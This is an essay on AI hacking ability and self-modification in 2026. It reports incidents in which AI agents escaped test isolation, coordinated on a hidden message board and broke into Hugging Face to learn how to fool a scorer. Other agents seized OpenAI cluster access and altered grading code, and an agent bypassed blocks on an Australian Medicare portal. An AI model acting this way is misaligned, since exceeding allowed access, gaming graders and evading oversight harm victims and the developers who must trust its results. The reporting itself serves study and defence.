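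The way the models got in may matter more than their speed. AISI reports that they treated the range as an open research problem, forming and testing hypotheses and building or repairing their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. They had no internet access, so they couldn't look anything up. This is good evidence against the view that language models can only replay attacks they have read about.

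The largest weakness in the result is that a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login details, but AISI says they effectively started like an attacker who already had a foothold. Zero Energy is therefore strong evidence that the models can move through a hardened network, but weaker evidence that they can get into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version.

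The range also had automated security controls but no security staff watching and responding. It was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to navigate but also fewer ways in. AISI had switched off the safeguards OpenAI uses to stop the public from getting this kind of help, so the test measured the models' capabilities rather than what a customer could get them to do.

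Even so, the people who built the range expected it to remain unsolved for much longer. The speed of progress surprised the institute, according to the AFP report in Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and the NCSC titled its response *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

### Flaws in the world's most used software

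A simulated network may have weaknesses that its builders overlooked because they were in a hurry. Haste is a weaker explanation for weaknesses in the major browsers and operating systems, where large companies and independent researchers have been looking for flaws for decades.

On 27 October 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five attacks, most of them sequences of several exploits, that an unreleased research model had built over the preceding months:

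- In Chrome, the attacker could run code on the victim's computer after a single click.
- In Safari, a chain of exploits also needed only one click.
- On Android, the model got past the lock screen. It extracted files from a locked Pixel 9 phone, according to Ticong (2026), in *Claude Builds Five Exploit Chains Across Major Platforms*.
- On Windows, the attacker could put a machine out of action from a distance.
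- On Linux, the attacker could run code on a remote machine without the victim doing anything.

These attacks are not equally serious, since disabling a Windows machine gives an attacker no control over it. The model also produced them in controlled tests. Human researchers build attacks on browsers and phones too, and win prizes for them at contests such as Pwn2Own, so no single attack on the list is beyond people. The range of targets is more unusual, because browser and phone security are specialised fields and few people could produce expert attacks on all five systems within months.

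OpenAI has similar results. In August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the top level of its own risk scale, in its forthcoming Astra model. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests the model found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the kernel, or core, of an operating system, and wrote working exploits for them. GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's specialised security model, found 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel and exploited 948 of them in testing.

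Of these two numbers, 948 is more informative because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real, while a reported flaw may be a false alarm or impossible to exploit. Neither number measures how much damage the flaws could do. A flaw that lets someone crash their own computer counts the same as one that gives a stranger control of a server.

The Linux project's records show that for several years its developers fixed about 500 catalogued vulnerabilities per release. Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* reports that the number rose to roughly 1,200 with version 7.0 and nearly 2,000 with version 7.2. People were finding more of the flaws the kernel already had, some perhaps years old, and the article stresses that the kernel didn't become more flawed. Not all the AI models used in this search are American. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, helped uncover more than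 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and other open-source projects, according to TechSpot (2026).

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, was less impressed. He complained in May that most AI-found bugs were duplicates that caused "pointless churn", according to Risky Bulletin's *Linux kernel discloses 442 CVEs as AI bugpocalypse settles in*. This is a good reason to distrust counts of reports, because many people run similar models on the same code and find the same bugs. It is a weaker objection to the count of fixes, since a duplicate doesn't need a second fix. But the kernel's maintainers give a catalogue entry to almost any fix that might affect security, so 2,000 entries may still include only a modest number of flaws that an attacker would want.

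Models have also found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret. These can matter more than a flaw in one program, because many programs rely on the same method and may all have to change. OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about such weaknesses in 2026. In their December statement, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the companies said that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and that they had restricted access to them. The restriction seems sensible, but it means outsiders can't judge how important the findings are.

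### How far to trust the developers' results

The same difficulty affects most of what the companies publish. They choose which successes to describe, and they benefit from a reputation for powerful models. They also have good reason to withhold details, since publishing a flaw before it is fixed would help attackers. Anthropic wrote that it was limited in what it could report about Mythos Preview. A working exploit is hard to fake, and the software's makers can confirm it, but we can't work out how often a model failed from a list of its successes.

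Outside tests with a fixed set of tasks do show the failures. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol, from the previous generation, solved 34 (15%). Neither model solved any in the hardest category, Elite. In a June 2026 test of 19 models on 300 servers, the best success rate was 69.3%.

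AI systems look better on older benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have read about the older ones in training, since people publish explanations and repairs once a flaw is known. Either way, the 100% shows that the old test had stopped being useful, and 39% is probably closer to the model's success rate on unfamiliar flaws.

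AISI has also tried models on a system that was not built as a test. Its staff spent two weeks using several models to search a staging copy of the institute's own research platform. AISI reports that they found several real problems, including a cloud configuration mistake that let an attacker impersonate other users. The institute's security staff had not noticed this mistake before, but they worked with the models during the search, so the models deserve only part of the credit.

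### Does hacking skill come with general ability?

The trends suggest that it is difficult to build an AI system that is excellent at programming but poor at hacking. AISI's doubling time for hacking tasks is 4.7 months, close to the 4.2 months it calculates for general software tasks from METR's results. The gains in hacking have also appeared at more than one company. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's conclusion that they were not limited to a single model family.

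The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that anyone can download, to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%. So even without the material that should have mattered most, the new model kept about five sixths of the gain (48 of 57.5 points).

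The filtering had a larger effect than this suggests, because it doubled the model's failures from 9.5% of the test to 19%. A harder test might have shown a bigger gap between the two versions, and some relevant material may have survived the filtering. Still, the 81% score most plausibly comes mainly from ordinary programming knowledge, since a model that can find out why a program crashes and repair it already has much of the knowledge an attacker needs.

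However, general ability explains only part of a model's hacking skill. In noze's comparison, GPT-6 Astra was far ahead of the other leading models in hacking, but it came third on an index of coding agents and last on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of academic knowledge, when the models could use tools. Models of similar general ability can evidently differ a lot in hacking skill, perhaps because their developers gave them different amounts of practice. General training seems to give models a high baseline of hacking skill, which specific training then raises.

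This supports the first two premises of the argument about hacking. Developers who make AI systems better at programming will also make them better at hacking, whether or not they intend to.

### Contests with professional hackers

Direct contests between AI systems and people are the best evidence on whether AI is superhuman at hacking. In 2025, Artem Petrov and Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research opened two hacking competitions to AI teams. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Cyber Capabilities with Crowdsourced Elicitation* (2025), reports that the best AI teams ranked in the top 5% of about 400 teams in one competition and the top 10% of about 8,000 in the other. These were open competitions, so many of the human entrants were not professionals.

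*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Justin Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a tougher comparison, in which ten professionals and several AI agents looked for vulnerabilities in a university's network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82% of its reports were valid. It raised more false alarms than the people did and had trouble using graphical interfaces. Some versions cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 an hour for a professional.

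One human did better than ARTEMIS, so by a strict standard the agent was not superhuman. But it ran on 2025 models, and AISI's measurements suggest that the models of late 2026 are far stronger. A repeat of the contest might well have a different winner, though we can't infer that from the 2025 result.

The case for calling AI systems superhuman is strongest on cost. GPT-6.2 Astra typically cost $168 to run on Zero Energy, which would pay for less than three hours of a professional's time at $60 an hour. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours for The Last Ones, an easier range, which would cost $1,200 at the same rate. These figures exclude what OpenAI spent developing the model and what AISI spent supervising it, but someone who already has the model doesn't pay for its development again.

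A second reasonable claim is that AI systems have more breadth than people. One model can work on a browser, a phone and an operating system kernel, and a company can run many copies of it at once. No human specialist can search 40 million lines of Linux code in that way. AI systems also do some parts of the work at superhuman speed, such as setting up the fuzzing laboratory, though the human time for that task is an estimate. AISI has the model's time for a complete attack on a hardened network, but no human time to compare it with.

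The evidence doesn't show that models can find flaws that the best specialists would miss even with plenty of time. GPT-6 Astra failed every Elite challenge, which is evidence against that model having this ability on the hardest targets. The evidence also doesn't show that models are better than people at avoiding detection. Testing this requires an opponent who notices the attack and changes the defences while it is under way. Anthropic has entered Claude in multi-day competitions against human opponents who could adapt, but Claude was defending a network against their attacks. AISI's ranges have so far not included a defender who adapts to a model's attack.

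## Does that skill work against real, defended targets?

Sceptics can accept these test results and still doubt that they matter much in practice. Real companies have staff who watch for intruders, software that raises alarms, and regular updates that fix known flaws. Attackers also have easier ways in than writing exploits. Leaving aside accidents and misuse by insiders, 22% of the breaches in Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* began with stolen login details, 20% with an exploited vulnerability, and 16% with phishing, meaning messages that trick people into giving something away. Some thefts take months of deception, which the tests so far have not measured. Defenders can also use the same AI models as attackers.

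Five incidents from 2026 show how far the sceptics are right. AI agents broke in themselves in three, AI helped find the flaws in a fourth, and people carried out the theft in the fifth, which was the most expensive.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets. *A big week for AI denialism*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer, called this the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI system designing and carrying out such an attack.

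OpenAI had been measuring its models' hacking ability with the benchmark ExploitGym. Each task requires an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret string, the "flag". The test computers were supposed to have no internet access, but some agents reached the internet anyway, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the machines that run Hugging Face's live service.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the attack at OpenAI's invitation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients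 often passed parts of their work on to others. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the rest.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) reported that the models had been trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained it, and they apparently attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still lists looking up solutions as a main cause, but agrees that many agents kept attacking days after they had the right flag. OpenAI's scorer did not check how the agents had obtained the flag, and the whole attack brought "no improvement on evaluation score".

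In its technical report, OpenAI counts 41 Hugging Face server processes in which agents ran their own code. The agents took full control of at least one machine, gained the equivalent of administrator rights over a cluster of computers, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the stolen data as a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. The company had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace its credentials, and OpenAI delayed some of its largest training runs.

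No person directed the attack, but people did a lot to make it possible. OpenAI's staff had switched off safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had given some agents far more computation than customers can buy. They had also set tasks that may have no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Hugging Face's users had also left login details exposed. One agent found 14 working sets, and others combined them with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software. Agents can therefore use stolen credentials too, so the sceptic gains little by pointing out that many attacks rely on them.

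The case for defence is better. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to separate serious signals from daily noise, flagged the intrusion. The company then used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. It stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned of its own agents' involvement only about a week after the breach. Ordinary access controls also blocked several of the agents' attempts.

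But the agents had already spent a weekend moving through Hugging Face's clusters. The company later changed its system so that serious alerts reach someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the alert about this intrusion took longer. The damage was probably small partly because the agents had such a limited goal. An intruder with the same access and worse intentions could have tried to destroy data or tamper with files that Hugging Face's users download.

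The figures for the scale of the attack are more reliable than the account of the motive. Investigators could count messages, but they inferred the motive from the agents' written reasoning. There was too much of it for them to read, so they left most of it to AI models they describe as often unreliable. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and concentrated on one week of events, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. Nobody has published the cost of the attack, which may have been far higher than the few hundred dollars of a typical run on a test network.

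### OpenAI's own research computers

After Hugging Face, agents turned to OpenAI's internal network. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material earlier agents had left behind and used it to gain administrator access to a research cluster. Five agents ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026).

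In this case, the hacking extended to the system's own development. Grading code determines which answers count as correct, so an agent that can change it can mislead its developers about what the model can do. The effect would be greater during training, which reinforces whatever the grader rewards. An agent that controlled the grader would therefore have indirect control over the weights.

The agents did not get that far. They were taking a test, which does not change a model's weights, and OpenAI began stopping the runs the same day. But the second model started from the files the first had left, without being trained on them. Because those files were still there, its agents made progress they might not have made alone. OpenAI's staff had cleared out an earlier message board on 5 July, after agents overloaded its server, but the agents had rebuilt it within days.

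### An Australian statistics portal

In a smaller, earlier incident on 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines entered non-public parts of a statistics service run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent got past repeated access blocks, opened non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server. As far as officials know, it did not reach any personal Medicare information.

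Someone seems to have asked the agent an ordinary research question, and there is no report that anyone asked it to break in. This case is quite different from the Hugging Face one, where the agents were at least supposed to be hacking something.

The Medicare breach is weak evidence of skill. A service that publishes statistics probably has weaker defences than the system that holds patients' records, and any competent programmer may find it easy to get around a block that stops an ordinary visitor. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

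The incident is stronger evidence about monitoring. OpenAI told the government only in September, more than ten weeks later, and the portal's operators apparently hadn't recognised the intrusion themselves before then. Monitoring helps only if somebody understands what it shows, and many public bodies have far less monitoring than an AI company does.

### The Binance theft

At the end of October, hackers stole $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Harrison (2026), in *Crypto survived cybersecurity awareness month… just*, called it the biggest theft of any kind in history. The FBI has linked it to North Korea.

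Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, summarises Binance's account of how the thieves got in. In June an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the thieves had tampered with. In September they approached another engineer through a genuine jobs platform and held several interviews, one with a supposed chief executive. They shared personal social media posts to build trust, then set a coding assignment whose files infected the engineer's work laptop. From there they used one of Binance's internal AI tools to reach other engineers' machines, and finally the system that authorises payments from the exchange's wallets.

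Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the only new thing about the theft was the victim's AI tool. In his view, every other step was possible without AI, and the attackers' abilities were not new.

This is a strong point for the sceptics. The most damaging hack of the year took almost five months and relied on charm, patience and a malicious download, none of which required a superhuman program. The argument has a gap, because the thieves may still have used AI. They could have had a model write the disguised malware or prepare the interviews, and Binance's investigators might have no way of telling.

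Segal's argument also points to a new risk from companies' own AI assistants. An internal assistant is useful because it can access many systems on an employee's behalf, but an attacker who takes over the employee's laptop may get the same access. Installing these assistants can therefore make hacking easier even if attackers' own models never improve.

Binance reported freezing or intercepting about $2.85 billion. Even if it recovers all of this, it will have lost about $3.5 billion. It also replaced 98% of the affected assets, but it used its own funds, according to Digital Journal's *Binance reveals hackers used fake job interviews, malicious code in $6-bn heist* (2026). That protected customers but recovered nothing from the thieves.

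### The PHP flaws

PHP is a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that its developers released emergency fixes on 21 October for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found with help from OpenAI and Google models. People chose what to audit, reported the flaws privately and released the fixes.

This would have clearly helped defenders if word hadn't leaked before the fixes were ready. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own sites as a precaution, because they feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before they were fixed.

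By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK had no reports of mass exploitation. On 30 October, Cimpanu (2026) reported in *Belarusian state hackers get on the data-wiping train* that hackers were using PHP bugs to get into Palo Alto Networks firewalls. On 1 November, Whittaker (2026) listed the flaws as actively exploited in *this week in security*.

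Fixes can take a long time to reach devices like these firewalls. A website's owner can install a new version of PHP directly, but the owner of a device that contains PHP usually has to wait for the manufacturer to build and test an update, then find a time to restart equipment that the whole office depends on.

### Who gains from finding a flaw first?

Defenders can use the discovery of a flaw to write a patch, and attackers can use it to write an exploit. A user is exposed from the day attackers have a working exploit until the day the user installs the patch. A user who installs the patch first is not exposed. If attackers find the flaw before anyone else does, the exposure starts before defenders know there is anything to fix.

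Verizon's 2025 report gives both figures for devices, such as firewalls, that connect a company's network to the internet. Owners completely fixed only about 54% of the flaws in these devices over the year, taking a median of 32 days. Attackers were exploiting at least half of the flaws by the day they were published, so a was already zero or less.

This limits how much harm AI can do by making exploits faster to write. If attackers used to need ten days after a flaw was published to write an exploit and now need one, a company that patches after 32 days is exposed for 31 days instead of 22. If they already attacked on the first day, writing exploits faster doesn't lengthen the exposure after publication.

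The number of flaws matters more. On average, the number of known flaws a company has yet to patch equals the rate at which new ones arrive times how long each stays unpatched. A company that needs ten critical fixes a month and takes a month to install each has about ten unpatched flaws at any time. If AI-assisted searches raise the number of fixes to forty a month, it will have about forty, unless it learns to install each fix in about a week. The number of fixes per Linux kernel release has already risen about fourfold. Attackers can also get clues about a flaw by comparing the software before and after the patch, and models can help them do this.

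In the longer run, the same searches could favour defence. Old software contains a finite number of flaws, and developers can have a model check new code before release so that the worst flaws never reach users. But this doesn't help with devices whose makers have gone out of business or whose owners never update them. Defence could well end up ahead on well-maintained software while everything else gets more dangerous.

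Defenders also can't always use the same models. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the July attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff had to run GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from Z.ai, on their own computers instead. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted security users. This solves the problem for a well-known company with its own chips and worldwide press attention, but a small business under attack may have neither.

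Older precautions still work. OpenAI concluded that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", and it recommends giving each account as few rights as possible, separating systems from one another and requiring strong authentication. It adds that no single control is enough, since agents may find a flaw in any one of them. Several independent barriers help because an intruder has to get past all of them. An agent with a one in ten chance against each of three barriers gets through one time in a thousand. If 700 such agents try independently, though, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 50%, and agents that share what they learn will do better.

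### How much of the sceptical case survives?

AI hacking also works outside laboratories. Agents took administrator-level control at Hugging Face, even though the company was running a live service with monitoring and its staff had not planted any flaws. OpenAI's own network did no better, although few organisations had more reason to expect an attack from AI agents.

Evidence is also growing that AI can deceive people. The Australian news agency AAP reported that an agent under test had used fake identities against a real person. AISI did not name the model, though Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a Californian non-profit, thought it was Anthropic's. This is still much less than the thieves did in the Binance case, where they kept up a false company through several interviews. The agents at Hugging Face persisted for days, but nobody has shown an agent building a victim's trust over months.

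The sceptics' strongest argument is about damage. In the three break-ins by agents, the victims lost some internal data and a lot of staff time, whereas people stole $6.34 billion. On 29 October, around the time of the Binance theft, Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *AI #192* that most of the important hacks so far had done no major damage because they were done by hired testers and well-meaning researchers. He did not expect this luck to last.

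Mowshowitz's explanation is more convincing than the idea that the models lack the ability. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to get a test score, and the one in Australia was trying to get spending figures. If the damage has been small mostly because the aims were harmless, it will stay small only until someone with harmful aims has a model this good. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including freely downloadable ones, to reach comparable ability soon.

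## In what ways can a neural network modify itself?

Breaking into a computer doesn't make an agent more capable unless the agent itself changes. A neural network can contribute to that change in four ways, from narrowest to widest: changing its own weights, rewriting its scaffold, improving the code that trains it, or helping to design and train a successor. Working systems of all four kinds exist, but none has yet shown gains that keep speeding up.

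### Changing its own weights

A model can influence its weights by writing the text it trains on. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built a system called SEAL that teaches a model the facts in a short passage:

1. The model reads the passage and writes a list of things that follow from it.
2. A training program adjusts a small set of added weights so that the model predicts these sentences better.
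3. The adjusted model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. After several attempts with different lists, the program trains the model to write more lists like the one that led to the best answers.

The model, Qwen2.5-7B, has about seven billion weights. It answered 32.7% of the questions correctly at the start, and training on the passage itself raised this only to 33.5%. Training on its own lists raised the score to 39.7%, and two rounds of practice at writing lists raised it to 47.0%. Its lists were then at least as useful to it as those written by GPT-4.1, a much larger and stronger model, which gave a score of 46.3%.

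Further rounds of practice added little. When the model learned one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones. The method is also slow. Judging one list means training and testing a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds, so a round with 50 passages and five lists for each takes two to three hours if the trials run one at a time. Somebody also has to supply the passages and the questions. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a "self-edit" could in principle be any code, but SEAL's model only chooses training data and a few settings for a fixed training procedure.

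By November 2026 a model could edit its weights without a training procedure. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave an open model with 27 billion weights its graded answers to maths problems, a programming session in which it could read and overwrite its weights, and 20 chances to run itself. They blocked all ordinary training. In one session the model found that about four fifths of its answers had run out of space before they were finished, while 96% of the finished ones were right. It compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers, then slightly reduced the difference between them in one early layer. This raised its score on new problems by 1.1 percentage points. In its best session it added 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type, and its score rose from 57.2% to 63.8%.

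Each of Fan and colleagues' eight sessions started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one, and the model withdrew its edit in five sessions. They stress that the model in use only got better over the eight sessions, but the rising score tracks the best attempt so far rather than compounding improvements.

Smaller models from the same family did much worse. The one with two billion weights made no edits. Those with four and nine billion added random noise to their weights and broke themselves, and the larger one's score fell from 47.5% to zero. This fits the premise that larger models are more capable, though each model had only one or two sessions.

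The successful edits seem to have removed a fault more than they added skill, since they mainly stopped the model from repeating itself until it ran out of space. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) studied the same fault in another small model. Ordinary training on 50 of the model's own answers fixed it within minutes, changing as few as 140 weights, and raised the model's maths score from 15% to 40–45%. When the model had plenty of room to answer, an edit that a frontier model made by reasoning about the weights scored five or six points higher than the trained edits. Combining the two kinds of edit worked better than either alone. Editing by reasoning can therefore find improvements that ordinary training misses, but nobody has shown it producing a large new ability.

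This kind of editing also takes patience. In *IWIBench* (2026), a benchmark for it, the strongest models stood out by repeatedly revising an edit while checking what else it damaged. A mid-ranked model overshot and could not recover.

### Rewriting the scaffold

Code is easier to edit than weights. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with a simple coding agent that had one tool for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights never changed.

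In each round the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring high scorers with few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own attempts at a benchmark, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system tests the new agent on ten tasks, and on more if it does well. The new agent joins the archive as long as it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

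After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source Python projects, up from 20% for the first agent. The system had added editing tools that could replace a few words instead of a whole file, and a procedure for making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best one.

When the researchers had the original agent make all the modifications, progress tapered off sooner. This is direct evidence that improvements compound, because the improved agents were better at improving agents. The new scaffold also worked with a model it had not evolved with, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5%. But the run took about two weeks, and the resulting agent was only comparable to the best open agent built by hand.

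The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents looked for their next improvement by following a fixed procedure that the researchers had written. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) describes a system that can rewrite that procedure too. This brought no clear advantage in coding. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the new system reached 26.7% and the old one 30.7%, although the new one started from a weaker agent.

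A more revealing experiment tested whether the system had learned how to improve agents in general. The researchers had it practise on agents that review scientific papers and design rewards for robots, then asked it to improve an agent that grades olympiad mathematics. With its improvement procedure frozen, the practised system produced a grader that scored 0.63 within 50 rounds, while an unpractised one typically stayed at zero. The gap is less impressive than it looks, because an agent scores zero until it gives its grade in the required format. When both systems could keep rewriting their procedures for 200 rounds, the practised one reached 0.64 and the unpractised one 0.61, a difference that could be due to chance. Practice gave the system a faster start but did not clearly raise its final score. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues write that they have not established unbounded or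 self-accelerating improvement.

Some apparent improvements in scaffolds come simply from using more computation. An agent that makes five attempts and picks the best will usually beat one that makes a single attempt, whoever wrote its code. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) therefore compared evolved scaffolds (or "harnesses") with simpler ways of using the same amount of computation. According to the summary in *Dalek* (2026), the evolved scaffolds had no consistent advantage, and their gains carried over to new tasks only to a limited extent. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) likewise attributes a large share of the gains in many settings to extra computation or to overfitting (adapting to the particular test tasks). The criticism probably applies in part to the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose best agents made repeated attempts. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench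 also doubled the starting score on Polyglot, which is evidence against overfitting, but repeated attempts would help on Polyglot too.

The underlying model also limits how far an agent can improve itself. *Dalek* reports that STOP, an earlier program that rewrites its own improvement code, got better from round to round with GPT-4 but worse with weaker models. According to *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), an agent's gains must eventually shrink if it can only ever reach a fixed set of changes and quality has a maximum, because it can do no better than the best change in the set. Fixed weights don't guarantee that this set stays fixed, since an agent may write tools that make new changes possible. But if the model stays the same, improvement levels off once new tools stop adding anything.

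### Improving the code that trains it

To get past that limit, a system has to affect the training process. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an agent that has done this on a small scale. A person gives AlphaEvolve a description of the problem, a working program, and an evaluator that scores programs automatically. The agent puts earlier programs from a database into a prompt and asks Gemini models for changes. It then runs and scores the new programs. It adds only the correct, top-ranked ones to the database for later prompts, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026).

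AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini models, shortened Gemini's training by 1% by making one of the matrix multiplication routines used in that training 23% faster.

The two percentages also limit how much more time could be saved by speeding up this routine. A routine that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If this saves 1% of total training time, the routine accounted for only about 5% of the total, so even an infinitely fast version would save no more than that. Shorter training also produces the same model sooner without improving it. If Google used the saved time for more training, the 2020 scaling law implies that 1% more compute would lower the prediction error by about 0.05%, and a self-improvement loop with gains this small would fade out almost at once.

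The time saved for engineers may matter more. Google DeepMind reported that optimising such routines had taken experts weeks and now took days of automated experiments. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system had become a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips by May 2026. It took two days to find better rules for managing a cache (a small store of frequently used data), a task that had taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The gain was presumably so large because experts had tuned that code much less thoroughly than Gemini's.

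Besides speeding up code, AlphaEvolve has redesigned much of a training procedure for one mathematical problem, including how that procedure sets the initial weights and measures error. In principle, the same search could find a better way to train language models, but each candidate would be hard to evaluate. AlphaEvolve can time a routine in moments, while the only sure test of a new training method is a full-sized run, because results from small runs may not hold at full size.

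People also have to decide what the evaluator should reward, which can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes mathematicians and other experts who spent many months finding out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

### Helping to build a successor

A successor can differ from the current model in everything, including its layers, data and training method. The academic systems do not go this far. Zhang and colleagues imagined the Darwin Gödel Machine rewriting its own training script but left this out, partly because training a new model takes a lot of compute.

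AI companies already use current models at most stages of building new ones. *The Myth of Recursive AI Self-Improvement* (Pickering, 2026) lists the main stages. A model expands a small set of human examples into a large training set, then ranks and filters the results. It also writes and debugs the training code. Once the new model exists, the old one looks for its weaknesses and writes new test cases, which engineers can use in the next round. Large models also produce training examples for smaller, cheaper ones.

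Pickering accepts all this but calls it assistance, because people still choose the goals, curate the data and set up the training. That is a fair description of who is in charge, but it leaves open how far the assistance could go. Researchers can measure how much the assistance speeds up their work without deciding whether to call it self-improvement.

Some of Pickering's evidence is already out of date. In April 2026 Pickering wrote that models do not initiate experiments, but in November the model in Fan's study chose which parts of itself to examine, designed its own tests and dropped edits that failed them. People still set the goal and built the tools.

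Pickering's argument about data is more serious. A 2024 paper in *Nature* found that models trained indiscriminately on other models' output gradually lose the rarer information that earlier models had learned. Suppose one in a thousand of a model's texts mentions some unusual fact, and a new model is trained on a thousand of these texts. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact, in which case the new model can't learn it or pass it on. Over several generations, many such facts could disappear.

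The word "indiscriminately" matters, however, because if a computer runs each generated program and discards those that fail, the new model learns from better examples than its predecessor produced overall. SEAL also kept only the notes that led to better answers. Generated data should therefore work well for programming and hacking, where results are easy to check, and less well for open-ended research. A successor also needs a full training run on chips that the company has to set aside, so even a lab whose models did all the research could not produce a new generation every day.

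### Why testing replaced proof

All these systems test a change to see whether it is an improvement. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a stricter rule. As *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) summarises it, his Gödel machine searches for proofs about itself and rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected utility, the quantity it is designed to maximise. If its assumptions about the world were true, it could never accidentally make itself worse.

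Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine for realistic tasks. Proving that a change will help requires an exact statement of what is to be proved, and nobody can write down exactly which tasks a coding agent will meet or how a model with billions of weights will respond to them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a new tool for running tests, which may confuse a coding agent whose model learned to work differently, even though the tool seems certain to help. For these practical reasons, they dropped the proof and kept whatever did well on a benchmark, which is why their system is named after Darwin as well as Gödel. Such proofs also have limits in principle.

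An agent can score well on a test by luck. Suppose all 80 agents in a run had a true success rate of 20%. On 60 tasks, the luckiest would typically solve about 20, which could be mistaken for an improvement from 20% to 33%. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 50% is well above that, and the researchers retested the leading agents on 200 tasks.

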